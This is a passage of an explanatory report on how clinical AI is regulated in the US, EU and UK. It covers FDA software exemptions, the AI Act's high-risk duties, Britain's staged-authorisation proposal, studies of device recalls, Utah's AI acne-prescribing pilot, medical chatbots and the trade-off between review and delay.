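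The policy is weaker where it assumes that a doctor with time can check a risk score. If a program reports half of every patient's true risk of a heart attack, a doctor who sees "8%" can confirm the blood pressure and smoking history, but can't tell from them that the figure should be 16%. The patient may then go without preventive drugs for years. Only a test on many patients would reveal the error. The FDA recommends that exempt programs come with a plain-language account of their data and validation results, but the company doesn't have to submit it for review. The separate requirement to show source attributes in health-record software ends on 28 December.

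Other parts of the policy are vague. The guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate, according to the National Law Review. The company will therefore make that judgement first. It is also unclear how far ahead a program must predict to avoid review, if 24 hours is too soon. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) say the FDA was sometimes too strict with low-risk software, but note that it made these changes without asking for public comment. They question whether it put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. They also point out that the agency can withdraw its leniency at any time.

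Even a program that clearly counts as a device may reach patients without review. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model although it had no FDA clearance, and there seems to be no public record of the agency acting on it.

### The American rule against discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by hospitals and clinics that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to their use of "patient care decision support tools", from AI programs to paper scoring charts, whether or not the FDA regards a tool as a device. Since 1 May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

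In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left the duty on decision tools in place.

What counts as reasonable depends partly on a hospital's size and on what the vendor has told it, so a small hospital with a secretive vendor may have to do very little. The duty to search is also too narrow in some cases. The cost-based algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race as an input, so a hospital that searched only for the listed inputs would never find it, even though the general ban would still cover such a tool.

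### Europe's two sets of rules

In the European Union a medical device needs a CE mark. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can declare that their products meet the rules, but other devices need a certificate from a notified body, a private or public organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs such a certificate. The maker has to run a quality system, present a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after the sale.

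A clinical evaluation doesn't have to include a finished trial of the product. NAVOY got its CE mark four months before its trial in Malmö ended, so the certificate can't have been based on the trial's final results.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's certificate.

- **Training data.** The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for. The maker must look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and try to correct them. It must also record where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected them.
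- **Documentation.** The maker must describe in a technical file how it built and tested the system, and the system must keep logs automatically.
- **Human oversight.** The design must let a person understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The hospital must give that job to someone with the training and authority to do it.

These rules set no minimum number of patients from any group, so a representative dataset can still contain too few people from a small minority to show whether the system works for them.

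Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties. For AI in medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The Act lists some other uses separately, including the triage of emergency patients, and the duties for those apply from 2 December 2027. The amendments also extend the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. This should make it easier for developers to use patients' ethnicity to check how well a model works for each ethnic group.

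The Act also gives products already on the market a grace period, which the amendments clarified, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most of these products are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A company with a poorly documented model therefore has a reason to launch it before August 2028 and then leave its design unchanged, although it may become less accurate as hospitals and patients change.

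### Britain's rules and its commission

In Britain, a manufacturer must register its device with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Devices above the lowest class also need a certificate from an outside body. Britain also accepts CE-marked products. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents.

Many AI products get no outside assessment because their makers self-classify them as Class I, the lowest class. As a result, regulators know little about the products' risks and benefits, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The MHRA has also confirmed that some programs are not medical devices, including those that only transcribe appointments, summarise them, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to check. An invented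 symptom in such a summary could still mislead the next doctor, and the MHRA advises users to consider what precautions they need.

The agency runs a programme called the AI Airlock, which is unrelated to the airlocks for exporting research files. Since 2024, the programme has let a small number of companies work with regulators on problems that existing rules handle badly, such as monitoring a model that keeps changing. Taking part does not authorise a company's product.

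In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent commission to design a better regulatory system. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, a doctor who co-wrote the medical algorithmic audit. Of the 761 people and organisations that answered its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that current rules are enough to ensure safety and performance (HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026)). Respondents chose to reply, so they may be more critical than most people who work with medical AI.

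The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its main proposal is a staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates (MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026)). Selected hospitals would use a new model under close supervision, and the maker would earn full authorisation with evidence from real patients. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, a public way to look up each device's safety record, and fines for makers that break the rules. None of this is law yet. The government has promised a formal response but has given no date.

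### What studies of authorised devices show

Several teams have checked how much the public can learn about FDA-authorised devices. John Lin and colleagues examined the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023 (JAMA Health Forum, 2025).

| Finding in the public summaries | Devices |
|---|---|
| No size given for the training data | 368 (53%) |
| No demographic information | 660 (96%) |
| A prospective study, which follows patients forward in time | 53 (8%) |
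| A randomised trial | 6 (1%) |
| Results for patients' health | 3 (less than 1%) |

Companies may have done tests that the summaries leave out, since the confidential files they send the FDA contain much more. But a hospital choosing between two products can't read those files, and neither can a doctor who wonders whether a program works in patients over 85. The low number of randomised trials is less surprising, since 510(k) clearance seldom requires one.

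Branden Lee and colleagues, also in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalls involved devices with no reported clinical validation.

This fits the view that more testing before sale would catch faults, but other explanations are possible. Large companies accounted for most of the recalls, and a widely used product has more users to notice a problem. A recall may also mean only that the company sent out a software update.

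The larger difficulty is that some of the 94% of devices without a recall may also work poorly. Staff notice when a program crashes or measures the wrong organ. They are much less likely to notice that it catches 75% of fractures when the maker reported 95%, because each missed fracture looks like an isolated mistake. Recall systems don't detect that kind of failure automatically, so finding it takes a study like the one at Stanford.

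### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying a form of staged release. Since 5 October 2026, it has allowed the company Nolla Health to use an AI system to issue initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the system then selects from approved creams and gels. It may not prescribe pills, or treat children, pregnant patients or people with severe acne.

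| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every prescription after the system has issued it |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample |

Published accounts of these stages differ. Bruce's report in Becker's Hospital Review and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) both describe a weekly sample in the last stage. The state describes a monthly sample of at least 10% and requires two physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*). The company's account in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) matches the state's.

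To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third can't begin before 28 December.

The agreement test is reasonably strict. If physicians agreed with 90% of the system's prescriptions in the long run, the system would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 prescriptions. But agreement is a weaker standard than correctness, because physicians who see the system's choice first may accept it too readily. The safety test is weaker still, because seeing no serious reactions in 500 patients would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 170.

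The last stage, in which physicians review a 10% sample of prescriptions, could miss rare mistakes. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong, the sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of the five. Physicians also review every case in which a patient reports a side effect or the system refers the patient to a human, which should catch some of the rest. A serious event returns the system to full review. Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and patients keep their right to sue.

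Acne is a sensible place to start testing AI prescribing, because a poor choice of cream rarely does lasting harm. For the same reason, a good result would be little evidence of whether AI should prescribe heart drugs.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board urged officials to suspend an earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The board had learned of the agreement only after the state made it, according to its letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Officials refused, saying that a physician was still checking every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). They have since tightened one rule, so that Doctronic must complete 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before it can advance, rather than 250 in total. Members of the board helped to develop the acne pilot,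 according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

It is unclear how the pilot fits with federal law. Utah can suspend its own rules but not the FDA's. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asked whether the tool is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA authorised it before the pilot began. The tool appears to meet the FDA's criteria for a medical device, since it analyses images for a medical purpose and gives its answer to a patient. The state has replied only that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's powers.

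### Tools that hospitals build for themselves

Device law mainly governs products that companies sell. An American hospital that trains a model on its own patients' data and uses it only on its own wards seldom seeks FDA clearance. European law exempts such tools from certification under conditions that include a ban on passing the tool to another organisation and a duty to explain why no product on the market would meet the patients' needs.

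There are good reasons for some leniency towards models that hospitals build themselves. A hospital knows its own laboratory codes and scanners, and can retrain a model without waiting for a regulator. Some hospitals, such as Duke, test their models carefully. But no outsider checks that hospitals do this, and a sepsis alert can harm patients whether the hospital built it or bought it.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. This seems right, though a framework for academic centres would not help patients at an ordinary hospital that adapts a downloaded model.

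### Chatbots that answer medical questions

A general chatbot can give medical advice without counting as a medical device if its maker does not present it as one. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is meant to support medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Many people will still ask it whether to go to hospital, and auditors have found cases where it underestimated emergencies. A company that sold a program to decide who needs an ambulance would have to show regulators how often the program was wrong.

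Doctors also ask general chatbots clinical questions. The chatbot's maker can't fully control this, and regulators have traditionally let doctors consult whatever they like.

The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them and monitor them. It proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The agency received more than 500 comments offering competing advice (RAPS's *GenAI*). In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the general approach but wants it limited to products that meet the legal definition of a device.

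That limit would exclude the biggest chatbots. Regulators could instead judge a product's intended use partly by how people use it and whether its maker designs features for those uses. A chatbot that connects to a patient's medical records is hard to describe as a general tool. But if every system that can answer a question about a headache needed clearance, companies might block such questions, and some people have nobody else to ask.

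### A broken data licence does not stop a sale

The FDA can authorise a medical AI model even if its developer breached a data use agreement to train it. The agency assesses whether a device is safe and effective, which such a model may be, and its reviewers don't normally ask to see the data licence.

The AI Act will require the maker of a medical AI system to record where its training data came from, but a notified body has no power to decide whether a company broke a contract with MIT. A data protection authority can act if the maker broke the GDPR, and European authorities have said that unlawful training can make later use of a model unlawful unless the model is anonymous.

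In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive people about their data. In 2022 it made the company formerly called Weight Watchers destroy algorithms built with improperly collected children's data. That remedy would be much harder to justify for a working sepsis program built with misused patient records. Deleting the program would vindicate the people whose records were misused, but patients in intensive care would lose its alerts. Fining the company or taking a share of its profits would punish it without harming those patients.

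Regulators could at least require companies to sign a statement of which datasets they used and under what terms, which would cost an honest company almost nothing. A false statement would then be an offence in itself. If regulators published the statements, data holders such as PhysioNet could see who had built products from their records.

### The case for lighter rules

Patients can also suffer while a useful tool waits for approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that badly calibrated rules could delay access and discourage investment. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) objects that device makers must satisfy both the EU's AI Act and its device law, while other industries won an exemption. The trade group wanted one procedure under device law. Duplicate paperwork does seem wasteful, though device law doesn't require representative training data as explicitly as the AI Act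 does.

Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how long hospitals would otherwise keep using a harmful tool. Suppose companies launch ten new tools. Nine would each prevent 50 deaths a year, and the tenth would cause 50. If a review delays all ten by six months, 225 people die whom the nine good tools would have saved. If the review catches the harmful tool, it prevents 50 deaths for every year that the tool would have stayed in use. The review therefore saves more lives than the delay loses only if hospitals would have taken more than four and a half years to stop using the harmful tool.

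More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model four years after outsiders reported that it performed poorly. Nobody has shown that the model caused deaths, but its history shows that hospitals can be slow to abandon a tool that works poorly.

If regulators could find a harmful tool within six months and make hospitals switch it off, a long review before sale would be hard to defend for most products. Existing monitoring is nowhere near that good, so lighter review currently means that faults last longer. The British commission's staged authorisation is a more convincing argument for speed, because a new model would reach some patients early while somebody watched the results. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the charity that did research for the commission, doubts that regulation alone will be enough. She says the real test will be whether the NHS has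 the staff, skills and systems to monitor the tools.
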